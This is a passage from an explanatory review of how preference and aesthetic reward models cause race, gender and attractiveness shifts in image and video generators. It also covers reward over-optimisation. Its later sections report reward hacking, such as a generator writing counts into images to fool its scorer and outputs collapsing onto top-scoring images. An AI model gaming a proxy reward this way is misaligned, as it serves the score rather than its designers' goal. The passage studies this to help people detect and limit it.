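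Magid and colleagues did not match the control to the other rewards by how much the picture changed, which is a weakness. A reward that redraws most of the image is more likely to replace the face than one that only smooths the background. This could explain part of the difference between HPS and the control, but it hardly explains the difference between HPS and the aesthetic predictor, which changed the race of many subjects in the opposite direction.

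If a reward model gives higher scores to White faces, minimising its score should produce fewer of them. Minimising HPS lowered the White share from 62% to 52%, and 16% of White subjects became Black. Minimising ImageReward left the White share unchanged, and 30% of non-White subjects still became White, about three times as many as under the control. Magid and colleagues correctly point out that, with both models, non-White subjects kept their race more often when the score was minimised than when it was maximised. But a simple preference for White faces doesn't seem to fully explain the ImageReward results.

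Perceived gender also changed. The classifier labelled more than 39% of the women as men after the researchers maximised ImageReward, and more than 26% after they maximised CLIP score.

### Scores for matched images

In the second part of the study, Magid and colleagues optimised nothing and instead compared reward models' scores on existing sets of images in which the people differ in race or gender and the rest stays roughly the same. One dataset, CausalFace, contains only faces. The other two, SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS, show people at work and in other settings. The reward models were PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP and VQAScore. VQAScore is the probability that a question-answering model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the text describes.

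The text prompts were of the form "A photo of a nurse" or "A photo of a dishonest person". For each reward model, dataset and prompt, the researchers fitted

$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race} \times \text{gender}) + \text{error},$$

where $s$ is the score, rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. The last coefficient allows the gender gap to differ between races. Suppose that for "A photo of a nurse", White women score 0.4 above White men, but Black women score only 0.1 above Black men. With White men as the baseline, $\beta_2$ is 0.4 and $\beta_3$ is −0.3. If the reward model scored only technical quality, and the images were equally good, all three coefficients for race and gender would be close to zero.

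The scores often differed by gender and race, and prompts about occupations produced the biggest gaps. Of the 30 prompts with the largest gender differences, an average of 27.4 named an occupation. For the interaction of race and gender, the average was 23.4. The effect was weaker in SocialCounterfactuals, probably because its images also show uniforms and workplaces that indicate the job. Most generated pictures include such clues, so the gaps measured on faces alone may overstate those in ordinary use.

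Magid and colleagues then compared the gender gap in scores for each occupation with women's share of its US workforce, using Bureau of Labor Statistics data. Men's faces tended to score higher for jobs that mostly men do, and women's faces for jobs that mostly women do. However, men's faces still scored higher in a substantial number of female-majority occupations, and there was no comparable group of male-majority occupations in which women's faces scored higher.

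Reward models learn correlations from their training data, as generators do. If most of the pictures of electricians that a reward model was trained on show men, it scores an image with a man's face as a better match for "A photo of an electrician". A designer who wants only a closer match between image and prompt then gets more male electricians.

Jobs do not explain all of these scores. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest across datasets and prompts, with White men above White women. The order stayed the same for negative prompts such as "dishonest". VQAScore ranked White subjects first for positive descriptions but well down the order for negative ones, as a model would if it only associated White people with good qualities. HPS and ImageReward instead seem to add points for White faces whatever the text, much like the constant bonus of 0.3 for men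 in the portrait example.

Few people type "A photo of a meek person" into an image generator, so the reward models may never have learned to score such prompts sensibly. Magid and colleagues accept that some of their prompts may lie outside the models' training data, but say the disparities were consistent across models and datasets. This concern applies most to the rankings under negative adjectives, and much less to the results for occupations, which are ordinary prompts and produced the largest gaps.

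### How far the scores explain the changed faces

The two parts of the study are consistent for HPS. HPS gives White faces higher scores, so a gradient that raises the score should make faces Whiter, and it did. It gives Asian faces the lowest scores, and Asian subjects turned White most often (93%, compared with 86% of Black subjects). Maximising ImageReward produces the same pattern, but the result of minimising it remains unexplained. Magid and colleagues say only that the rankings "could directly explain" the convergence.

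PickScore doesn't fit this explanation. Its rankings leaned slightly in the same direction as those of HPS, yet optimising it made the collection less White and more Black. When the preference is small, an average ranking over finished images evidently predicts the gradient's direction poorly. The gradient follows whatever change to an individual image raises the score fastest. That might be a change to the lighting or the clothes, and the generator may change the face along with it.

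The study also leaves the sexualisation unexplained. The matched sets vary race and gender, but none compares the same person in more and less clothing. PickScore may reward bare skin on women, or it may reward something harmless, such as a livelier pose, that the generators have learned to associate with bare skin in pictures of women. The second possibility would be a case of the first explanation. Scoring pairs of images that differ only in clothing, for both women and men, could distinguish between the two possibilities.

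The generators' correlations alone can't explain the results for race. The generators and starting images were the same for every reward, yet HPS ended with 95% White subjects and the aesthetic predictor with 44%. The correlations could still contribute, since each reward favours different lighting and styles, and each style may come with its own mix of faces. The argument therefore relies heavily on the scores on matched images.

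### Are the pairs really matched?

Some of the matched images also differ in earrings, facial hair or small background details. Magid and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that strict counterfactuals for race do not exist, because there is no agreed version of the same photograph with only the race changed. The images may also differ in ways that are harder to spot, such as how attractive the faces are. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that several preference models give higher scores to more attractive faces, though the effect was smallest for ImageReward.

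A stricter design changes only one property of a photograph. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026; not the Xu who led the work on ImageReward) lightened or darkened the skin in 210 photographs of real faces in small steps, leaving every other pixel alone. PickScore and the aesthetic predictor gave their highest scores close to the original photograph and lower ones after a change in either direction, whereas a model that scored light skin as quality would have given higher scores as the skin got lighter. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered their scores about as much. These two models therefore seem to penalise the editing, whatever the skin tone. HPSv2's scores hardly changed.

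The same edits gave a different result on generated faces, where the aesthetic predictor's scores rose steadily as the skin got darker. When Xu picked the highest-scoring of four versions of each generated face, the choice was about one step darker than a random pick on a six-step skin-tone scale. This effect did not appear with real faces. Xu concludes that audits on synthetic images give the wrong direction and size for a bias.

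That is a serious warning for anyone who wants to know how a reward model scores photographs of real people. It matters less here, because a reward model that steers a generator scores only generated images. If it gives higher scores to darker generated faces, the generator will produce more of them, even if the higher scores come from a quirk in how generators render light skin. The direction of the effect also matches the noise-optimisation results, in which the aesthetic predictor reduced the share of White subjects from 62% to 44%.

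Xu does not claim to refute Magid and colleagues, because race involves hair and facial features as well as skin tone. Both studies can be right about HPS. Its preference for White faces, if real, would then depend on features other than skin lightness.

### What the aesthetic predictor keeps

Developers also use the aesthetic predictor to choose training images. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited this use in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*. They took about 1.2 billion English-captioned images that the predictor had scored at 4.5 or more, and checked which words were unusually common in the captions of images scored above 6.5, a popular cut-off for high quality.

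Captions that mention women appeared above the cut-off more often than expected by chance, and captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people appeared less often. Mentions of Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were over-represented, while mentions of Jews and Muslims were under-represented. Captions with words for Asian or African people were also better represented than those with words for European people. This fits the noise optimisation results, but Taylor and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, that people seldom say in captions that someone is White.

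Captions alone don't show that the predictor scores gender. It rates photographs from independent artists and photographers highly, and they may take more careful portraits of women. Whether the predictor is scoring gender or careful portraiture hardly matters to a designer who filters training data, since the selected images contain more women either way. But the distinction matters a lot when deciding between the first two explanations, and the matched images are better evidence for that.

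The audit also found that a single person at LAION, the non-profit that released the predictor, built it and chose the mix of training data by his own taste. About 60% of the 428,632 training images came from an English-language photography contest site. Most of the others were AI-generated, and 50 volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings for those. The predictor's scores are consistent with the raters' likely tastes. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, only 177 scored 6.5 or more, and none came from the museum's African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. In a second art collection, realistic cityscapes, landscapes and portraits scored highest, and abstract paintings scored lowest.

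### Training the weights of a video generator

Most designers who use these reward models train the generator's weights instead of optimising noise. Magid and colleagues leave other methods to future work. They also note that one-step generators, which learn to copy slower ones, have biases of their own. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest available test of weight training, though it studies video. It traces gender and race from people's choices between images, through the reward models fitted to those choices, to video generators trained on the rewards.

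They started with pairs in which people had chosen between a picture of a man and a picture of a woman doing the same activity. In the data behind HPSv2.0, people chose the man more often for 18 of 26 activities. In the Pick-a-Pic data behind PickScore, they chose the woman more often for 11 of 18. Neither result is strong. Flipping a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 18 of 26 about 8% of the time, and at least as uneven as 11 of 18 about half the time.

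The reward models differed more clearly. Cai and colleagues generated 100 images for each combination of gender, ethnic group and activity (42 activities), and scored them against prompts that left the gender open, such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies". CLIP, the starting point for PickScore and both versions of HPSv2, scored images of women 0.07 standard deviations higher than images of men. After these models were fitted to human choices, HPSv2.0 scored images of men 0.60 standard deviations higher, while HPSv2.1 and PickScore stayed close to CLIP's result.

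The researchers then trained the same video generator separately on each reward. They also made two reward models from 2.94 million pairs of images. In each pair, one image showed a man and the other showed a woman of the same ethnic group doing the same thing. For one model they labelled the man as the preferred image in every pair, and for the other they labelled the woman. Both models also learned from the same 537,660 additional pairs. The table converts the published gender scores into the share of men in the videos.

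| Reward used in training | Score of men minus women | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Man always preferred | +1.53 | 98% |
| Woman always preferred | −0.74 | 65% |

In all five cases, the videos moved in the direction of the score gap. The two custom rewards provide the clearest causal evidence for the second explanation. When the researchers reversed the gender labels, the generator's output moved the opposite way, even though the generator's own correlations had not changed.

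The size of the gap is a much worse guide to the size of the shift. HPSv2.1 shifted the videos further towards women than the custom reward did, even though its gap was about a seventh as large. This may be partly because the table's gaps are in standard deviations, while training responds to the raw scores. HPSv2.1 may also reward other things that this generator associates with women. A designer who finds a small gender gap in a reward model therefore can't assume that the side effect will be small.

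When a designer combines several reward models, no single one necessarily determines which way the output shifts. T2V-Turbo, a published video generator trained on HPSv2.1 and two models that compare video with text, showed more men than its base model (92% versus 88%).

On race, the video study's results differ from those of Magid and colleagues. When Cai and colleagues scored images of seven ethnic groups, HPSv2.0 gave its highest scores to Middle Eastern people and HPSv2.1 to Latino people, so neither version scored White people highest, though the differences were small. The results may differ partly because these images showed whole scenes, while many of those used by Magid and colleagues were plain faces.

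The share of White people in the videos changed little with training on the rewards. It was 89% before training, 87% after HPSv2.0, 93% after HPSv2.1 and 88% after PickScore. These shares are converted from Cai and colleagues' figures, which report race as a deviation from an even split. The figures are consistent only if the split is among the groups that appeared in each generator's videos, and those groups varied. A generator that starts at 89% has little room to rise, so this is a weak test of the collapse that Magid and colleagues saw. However, the few Black and East Asian people in the original videos were gone after training on either version of HPSv2.

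If the reward model is the problem, the obvious remedy is to change its training data, and the custom rewards show that this works for gender. Cai and colleagues chose not to train a neutral reward model because their generator already showed men 90% of the time, and a reward that ignores gender would not have corrected that. A designer who only wants to avoid side effects could use a neutral reward, but getting an even mix from such a generator requires one that favors women. Even with the reward model that always preferred women, the videos still showed almost two men for every woman.

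## Where reward models get their preference for attractive faces

Preference models learn from people's choices, so they may pick up unwanted preferences from those people. Cai and colleagues looked for a gender preference in the choices and found only weak signs of one. The evidence is clearer for facial attractiveness, which prompts and rewards seldom mention. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, by Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, traces a preference for attractive faces from human raters, through reward models, to generated portraits.

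### Ranking photographs that people think are fake

The researchers recruited 51 people online and kept the responses of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in every set were real photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". Participants also rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face seemed, from 0 to 100.

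The main analysis compares only the two real faces in each set, because a generated face can rank low for errors such as a smeared ear or too many teeth. If generators make fewer such errors on attractive faces, people who care only about errors will seem to prefer attractive faces. Photographs have no generation errors, so if people who believe a generator made both photographs still rank the more attractive one higher, fidelity is an unlikely reason. Fidelity could matter, though, because photographs differ in lighting and focus, and better-looking celebrities may get better portraits.

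For each pair of photographs, Mannering and colleagues subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked face from that of the higher-ranked one. They then averaged the differences for each participant. These averages tended to be above zero under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic one (p = 0.0006), so people favoured the faces they found attractive even when asked about fidelity.

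A separate test compared the two groups, because those two p-values don't show whether the wording mattered. The preference for attractive faces was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028), but the test only looked for a difference in one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.056. The evidence that wording matters is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the preference.

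Participants rated the faces after ranking them, and some may have given the faces they ranked highest better attractiveness ratings to be consistent. Participants also tended to rank trustworthy-looking faces higher, though less clearly. Familiar faces had no significant advantage, so people were probably not just favouring celebrities they recognised.

In a second analysis, Mannering and colleagues paired the less attractive photograph in each set with the more attractive generated face, and used participants' choices to simulate a leaderboard with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The generated faces finished at 1562 and the photographs at 1438, a gap that corresponds to the generated faces winning about two comparisons in three. The wording of the instruction hardly mattered, as the equivalent win rates were 66% under the fidelity instruction and 68% under the aesthetic one. The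 researchers chose these pairs to have a large gap in attractiveness (average ratings of 68 and 34), so the result shows that attractiveness can skew a leaderboard but doesn't measure how much it skews any real one.

### What annotators were told to prefer

If wording does affect the choices, it should also affect the reward models, because their annotators worked from quite different instructions.

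The web app that collected PickScore's training data asked users to click the image they preferred and gave them no criteria. *Pick-a-Pic* reports that PickScore often chooses more pleasing images than CLIP does, sometimes ones that follow the prompt less faithfully.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired contractors to produce the data for *Human Preference Score v2* and told them to consider "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". The guidelines also covered how well an image matches its prompt, but gave priority to visual appeal and image fidelity. For example, if the prompt asked for a cat with two horns, a well-drawn cat with elf ears instead of horns should rank above a blurry, malformed one. Annotators were to rely on the prompt mainly when two images were about equally appealing.

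Xu and colleagues relied much less on annotators' personal taste when they collected the data for ImageReward. Annotators judged whether an image matched the prompt, whether it showed things in their true shape (fidelity), and whether it was harmless. Before ranking the images, they rated each one on three seven-point scales and ticked boxes for problems such as malformed bodies. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the ratings. Taste still affected the ratings, because the annotation document describes images with the top fidelity rating as "beautiful and coordinated".

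Two other models fall somewhere in between. In *HPSv3*, which introduced the newest model in the HPS family, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) had annotators choose between images by aesthetics, match with the prompt and overall coherence. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, and training used only pairs on which they agreed strongly. That removes one person's odd choices but keeps any taste that nearly everyone shares. Ma and colleagues also added real photographs, using the aesthetic predictor to pick the top 10% in each category. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) introduced MPS (Multi-dimensional Preference Score), which was trained on separate choices about aesthetics, match with the prompt, detail and overall preference.

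### Editing one feature at a time

To see what these models reward, Mannering and colleagues edited 40 features, including "young", "wearing lipstick" and "attractive", in 100 celebrity portraits. They used a diffusion autoencoder, a network that turns a picture into an adjustable code and redraws it with one feature made stronger or weaker. They made four random edits per feature to each portrait, which gave 16,000 images. Each reward model scored every image with the caption "a photo of a face", and the researchers calculated how closely the score followed the strength of each edit.

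| Reward model | What annotators judged | Correlation of score with attractiveness | Other strong correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic appeal and fidelity, then prompt match | 0.68 | Chubby (−0.58), oval face (0.49) |
| PickScore | Personal preference | 0.64 | Young (0.56), oval face (0.55) |
| HPSv3 | Aesthetics, prompt match, coherence | 0.52 | Oval face (0.47), chubby (−0.45) |
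| MPS | Aesthetics, prompt match, detail, overall preference | 0.49 | Pointy nose (0.49), chubby (−0.46) |
| ImageReward | Prompt match, fidelity, harmlessness | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39), necklace (−0.34) |

Attractiveness had the strongest correlation of all 40 features for every reward model except ImageReward, where it came fourth. For CLIP it was not in the top five, so its correlation was at most 0.27 in either direction. PickScore and the HPSv2 models began as CLIP, so they seem to have acquired the preference from the human choices they were trained on.

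Attractiveness was also not in the top five for the other comparison model, the aesthetic predictor. Mannering and colleagues class this model as not trained on human preferences, but it learned from people's ratings of how good pictures look. Learning from human taste evidently doesn't always produce a strong preference for attractive faces.

The order in the table fits the idea that asking about taste strengthens the bias, and Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward's instructions could plausibly explain its low correlation. But five models is a small sample, and the models differ in more than their instructions. ImageReward, for example, builds on BLIP instead of CLIP.

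The images that annotators compared could matter too. In the training data of Wu and colleagues, the images in a group came from different generators. If the generator that made the fewest errors also drew the most attractive faces, annotators who cared only about errors would often have picked the more attractive face, and the reward model would have learned to favor attractiveness even though the annotators ignored it. ImageReward's images came from a collection made with Stable Diffusion, so this problem should be smaller there. To separate the effect of the instructions' wording from the effect of the images, researchers could collect choices on the same images under two different instructions and train a reward model on each set.

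### Real photographs and fuller captions

Editing a face to be more attractive can also make it younger or more feminine, or simply produce a cleaner image. Mannering and colleagues accept that their edits can't rule this out, so they also scored unedited photographs. They did this mainly with HPSv3, because they took it to be the only one of the preference models trained on real photographs. (The data of Wu and colleagues include 28,272 real photographs too, so HPSv2 could have had the same check.)

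HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in two sets of photographs, one with beauty ratings from 1 to 5 and one with yes-or-no labels. Attractiveness therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in the scores. The correlation is weaker than the 0.52 for edited faces, but it was measured without any editing software.

The researchers then predicted HPSv3's scores from all 40 features at once with LASSO, a regression method that drops weak predictors as its penalty increases. Attractiveness stayed in the model until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next feature, wearing a hat, stayed only until 0.25. Neither youth nor gender was in the top five. But LASSO tends to keep only one of several overlapping predictors, so youth and gender may still have contributed.

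With detailed captions written by a language model, the correlation with attractiveness usually fell but did not disappear, perhaps because the reward model had more in the image to check against the text. For ImageReward, the correlation disappeared. Results from the bare caption "a photo of a face" therefore probably overstate the bias for people who write long prompts.

One pair of images shows how attractiveness can outweigh quality. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator from 2022, drew an attractive face with misshapen irises and unnatural teeth. GPT-Image-2, from 2026, redrew a blurred copy of that image as an unattractive face with no obvious flaws. Four reward models, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS, all gave the Stable Diffusion image the higher score.

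### What happens to generated faces

Mannering and colleagues applied the rewards to generators, because a correlation with the score doesn't guarantee that a reward will change the faces a generator draws. They measured the result with a separate network, trained on attractiveness ratings of real photographs, that gives each face a value from 0 to 1. Its values matched the yes-or-no labels for 81% of the photographs held back from training.

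Three rounds of training raised the predicted attractiveness of faces from both Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained on HPSv2.1 with AlignProp, and a small face generator, trained on PickScore with DRaFT. The faces also became more alike in attractiveness, partly because many were already close to the top of the scale. They looked younger, and more of them were women.

For the DRaFT generator, the researchers compared 1,000 faces made from the same starting noise before and after training. The faces became younger and more feminine, and many non-White faces became White. Magid and colleagues saw the strongest shifts towards White faces with HPS and ImageReward, not with PickScore, so the generator may have contributed to the change in race. It was trained only on celebrity portraits and may link youth and attractiveness with White faces more strongly than a general-purpose generator does. If so,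 the change in race comes from the generator's correlations, and the reward model only pushes it towards attractiveness.

With the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and HPSv2.1 as the reward, 20 steps of noise optimisation raised the average predicted attractiveness of PixArt-α's faces from 0.15 to 0.87. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, even though HPSv2.1 takes the prompt as input and the faces no longer matched it. SDXL-Turbo was not very good at drawing unattractive faces even before optimisation. The predicted attractiveness of its faces started at 0.49 and rose to 0.69.

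Drift probably doesn't explain these changes, because the starting images were ordinary results for the prompt, and new random noise would have given about 0.15 again on PixArt-α. But the experiment had no control reward, so it is difficult to say how much of the rise any reward for cleaner, smoother images would have caused.

A smaller experiment tracked gender, age and race in 300 PixArt-α images, 100 each from prompts for an unattractive face, a face and an attractive face. After 50 steps, 61 men had become women and only 3 women had become men. Nearly all the faces that changed age group looked younger, and many of them moved into the 16–24 group. The classifier labelled every face White before and after, so this experiment gives no information about changes of race.

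A preference for attractiveness alone could have caused much of the gender shift. If most of the attractive faces PixArt-α draws are women's, a reward for attractiveness will produce more women, just as a flawless reward for age produced more men in the portrait example. Comparing the share of women among equally attractive faces before and after optimisation would show whether HPSv2.1 also rewards femininity directly. Mannering and colleagues don't report that comparison.

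### Why another study found a shift towards men

Magid and colleagues reported a change in the opposite direction. Maximising ImageReward turned more than 39% of images of women into images of men, and maximising CLIP score did so for more than 26%. Both studies used ReNO with versions of PixArt-α, so the generator is not the most likely explanation for the difference.

The rewards are a better candidate, since training on either HPSv2.1 or PickScore produced more women in the video study by Cai and colleagues. The edited faces show that the reward models disagree before any generator is involved. PickScore's score rose with arched eyebrows (0.52) and lipstick (0.51). CLIP's score fell with heavy makeup (−0.33) and lipstick (−0.31) and rose as a face was made more male (0.28). ImageReward's score fell with necklaces and rose with bushy eyebrows (0.32), which also suggests a lean towards men.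 HPSv2.1's lean is less clear from these edits, because its score rose with both rosy cheeks and bushy eyebrows.

The prompts also differed. The bare caption "A photo of a face" gives a reward model little to match except a face. Magid and colleagues used prompts for 15 occupations, including firefighter, pilot and CEO, and reward models score men's faces higher for many jobs. Changing the prompt may be enough to reverse a weak preference. CLIP favoured more male faces with the bare caption but scored women slightly higher than men for the everyday activities in the video study.

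Some of the women in the occupation study were probably also easy to lose, because their images were generated from specially searched starting noise, whereas Mannering and colleagues used ordinary noise.

The two sets of figures also measure slightly different things. The 39% is the share of women who became men, which any men who became women would offset in the overall mix, whereas the 61 and 3 are counts in both directions. The methods of classifying gender differed too. Magid and colleagues used CLIP's own image representation, which is risky when CLIP score is the reward, because optimisation may change what CLIP detects more than what a person would see.

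The difference between the reward models probably matters most, but these two studies don't show how much the prompts contributed. A direct test would be to optimise the same starting noise with ImageReward and with HPSv2.1, using the bare face prompt and then the occupations for each. A designer who switches to ImageReward to avoid overly attractive faces may get more men and more White faces instead.

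### Subtracting attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues propose correcting the score after the reward model has produced it. If $S$ is the original score and $A$ is the face's predicted attractiveness, the corrected score is

$$\hat{S} = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1.$$

Suppose the score rises by an average of 2 points from the least attractive faces ($A = 0$) to the most attractive ($A = 1$). Setting $\beta_0$ to −2 would remove that trend, and −1.5 would leave a quarter of it. The method chooses the two numbers by minimising

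$$\|S - \hat{S}\|^2 + \lambda\, I(A; \hat{S}).$$

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. In the second, $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much someone could learn about the corrected score from the face's attractiveness. It is zero when the two are unrelated. $\lambda$ sets the weight given to removing this link. Because the first term penalizes any change to the scores, the correction usually leaves a little of the link in place.

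To test the correction, the researchers generated 10,000 faces with each of five generators and scored them with the four most biased reward models. They fitted it on 1,000 faces per generator and applied it to the other 9,000. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 pairs of reward model and generator, the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.05, and the highest after correction was 0.11.

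It is less clear that the corrected scores still reflect image quality. Mannering and colleagues split each generator's faces into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half, and measured how closely each half resembled real photographs. The correction barely changed the results. But even before the correction, the lower-scoring half was the more realistic one in 6 of the 20 cases, so this measure could hardly have detected a loss of useful information.

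The correction also has no term for the prompt. Mannering and colleagues want the score to depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it, so a designer would have to switch the correction off for "a photo of an attractive face". For "a photo of an unattractive face", removing the link between attractiveness and the score isn't enough, because the score should fall as the face becomes more attractive.

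All of these results are for finished images. Mannering and colleagues did not train a generator on the corrected score or use it for noise optimisation, so they have not shown that it prevents the side effect. A small remaining correlation could still cause a large shift, since HPSv2.1's slight preference for women had a large effect in the video study.

The attractiveness predictor would also become part of the reward, and its training labels reflect particular people's ideas of beauty. If it gives young women the highest values, the correction takes the most points away from them, which could cancel the shift towards young women or overshoot. A generator trained on the corrected score could also exploit the predictor's mistakes, since any detail that lowers a face's predicted attractiveness would earn points, even if people didn't find the face less attractive.

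Better data would avoid the need for a predictor. Mannering and colleagues suggest trying different wordings, controlling how long annotators take, and asking about several qualities separately. Participants who took longer over the survey showed less bias, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Separate questions are unlikely to be enough alone, because MPS was trained on answers to such questions and its score still had a correlation of 0.49 with attractiveness.

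## Third explanation: training pushes the reward too far

When Black and colleagues rewarded a generator for drawing the right number of animals, it began writing the number in the picture. LLaVA scored the images, as it had with the cartoon animals, and treated the written number as the number of animals. One image showed eight turtles below text resembling "six turtles".

According to the third explanation, side effects come from the amount of optimisation, because the score matches the designer's goal near the base model but not further from it. LLaVA's descriptions, for example, may be a fair guide to the number of turtles in ordinary pictures, which rarely have writing on them, but they stopped being a fair guide when training produced a different kind of picture.

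### Where the score stops tracking the goal

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's judgements, then optimised against the proxy and tracked the gold score. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, but fell once the divergence grew large enough. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that the turning point must depend on how many comparisons the proxy learned from.

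The portrait example can show the same rise and fall. As before, the scorer gives 1 to an old face and 0 to a young one. Now suppose it also gives 3 to a close-up of wrinkled texture with no face in it, and that one in 10,000 of the base model's pictures looks like this. A designer who checked the scorer on 1,000 portraits would probably never see one. The formula for $p^*$ gives these results:

| | Average score | Old faces | Faceless textures |
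|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | 20% | 0.01% |
| $\beta$ = 1 | 0.41 | 40% | 0.1% |
| $\beta$ = 0.5 | 0.69 | 64% | 1.7% |
| $\beta$ = 0.25 | 2.13 | 39% | 58% |

Between the last two rows, the average score triples while the share of old faces drops by more than a third. A designer who watched only the score would think training was going better than ever.

### Why a few images win

Without a KL penalty, nothing limits the textures. A generator's average score is highest when every image has the top score, so the ideal generator by score alone makes only the top-scoring image for each prompt. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* and conclude that this collapse is inevitable without some restraint, however good the reward is. Clark and colleagues had blamed deficiencies in existing rewards.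 Both have a point, because even a flawless age scorer would favour the single oldest-looking face, but only a flawed one would favour a wrinkled texture.

The unmentioned attributes then come from the highest-scoring image. Suppose the two best portraits are a woman who scores 0.91 and a man who scores 0.90, and the base model draws these two images equally often. With $\beta$ = 0.5, the woman becomes 1.02 times as probable as the man. With $\beta$ = 0.01 she is 2.7 times as probable, and with $\beta$ = 0.001 about 22,000 times. Nearly every portrait at that last setting shows her, with her race, her clothes and the wall behind her, even though the base model draws most old people as men. Correlation alone would have kept the share of men between 45% and 80%.

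If many images tie for the highest reward, as they may when a reward levels off at a target, a very weak KL penalty keeps their relative proportions the same as in the base model. With no penalty, any mixture of them scores equally well, and which mixture the model learns depends on accidents of training.

Training can also lose variety that the formula would keep, because the generator learns only from the images it draws. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the KL penalty also acts only on those images. Once the generator stops drawing some kind of picture, the penalty has no examples it can use to bring that kind back.

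### Forty-five animals

*PRDP*, a 2024 conference paper, reported an early measurement of over-optimisation in image generators. It introduced a training method with a KL penalty and compared it with DDPO, which had no penalty, on the 45 animal names from Black and colleagues' experiments. Both methods trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 250 rounds to raise the LAION aesthetic score. The paper kept HPSv2 and PickScore, which take the prompt into account, out of the training and used them as outside checks.

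| | Aesthetic score (the reward) | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| DDPO | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |
| PRDP, KL weight 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| PRDP, KL weight 1 | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP, KL weight 10 | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |

DDPO nearly reached the top of the 10-point aesthetic scale by ignoring the prompt and drawing similar images for every animal. The aesthetic predictor doesn't receive the prompt, so its score doesn't fall when the prompt asks for a frog and the image shows a goat. PRDP with a weak penalty had the same problem. With the strongest penalty, PRDP achieved about half of DDPO's aesthetic gain and kept the HPSv2 score at the base model's level.

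These runs don't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of optimising less, since the run with the best HPSv2 score also had the smallest aesthetic gain. A fairer comparison would be with a DDPO run that stopped at an aesthetic score of 7.45.

The outside checks are also limited, because a second reward model can't help detect a side effect that it rewards too. PickScore and the newer HPSv2.1 both give higher scores to attractive faces, so their scores on portraits could keep rising while everyone in the pictures became younger and prettier.

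### What goes wrong under each reward

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares the damage from different rewards. The researchers trained Janus-Pro, which builds an image from a sequence of tokens instead of removing noise, for about 3,000 steps on each reward.

With HPS as the reward, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but the images did worse on checks of their objects and their match with the prompt. The images had vivid backgrounds and unrealistically strong colours. Shortly after step 1,200, the scores began to collapse.

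Two other rewards measured how well the image matched the prompt. Grounding DINO is an object detector, and ORM is a vision-language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether an image fits its prompt. Training on either one produced simpler scenes built around the requested objects, with less variety and realism, and the aesthetic and preference scores fell. Combining HPS and Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours still looked wrong.

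Under every reward, the images also contained broken structures, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether reward models penalise such faults, Hong and colleagues scored 202 pairs of images, each with one intact image and one faulty one. HPS gave the intact image the higher score in 53% of pairs, barely above chance, and the aesthetic predictor did so in only 42%.

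Their remedy is an extra reward called ArtifactReward. A general vision-language model is asked whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the probability it assigns to "no" is the score. An automatic search refined the wording of the question using only about 200 example images. ArtifactReward scored the image without artifacts higher in 80% of the pairs.

When Hong and colleagues added it to HPS, GPT-4o's realism ratings rose from 0.45 to 0.58 for the smaller version of Janus-Pro and from 0.47 to 0.66 for the larger one. Its aesthetic ratings fell from 0.61 to 0.55 and from 0.65 to 0.58 respectively, as the colours became less extreme.

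The same ratings raise some doubt about how much of the damage came from training. The smaller generator's realism rating was only 0.36 before any reward training, so training on HPS alone had improved it. The larger generator's rating fell from 0.55 to 0.47. Hong and colleagues show convincingly that existing rewards fail to remove broken structures, but not that the rewards cause them. A reward model that can't detect a fault will leave it in place even with very little optimisation.

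### Measuring lost variety

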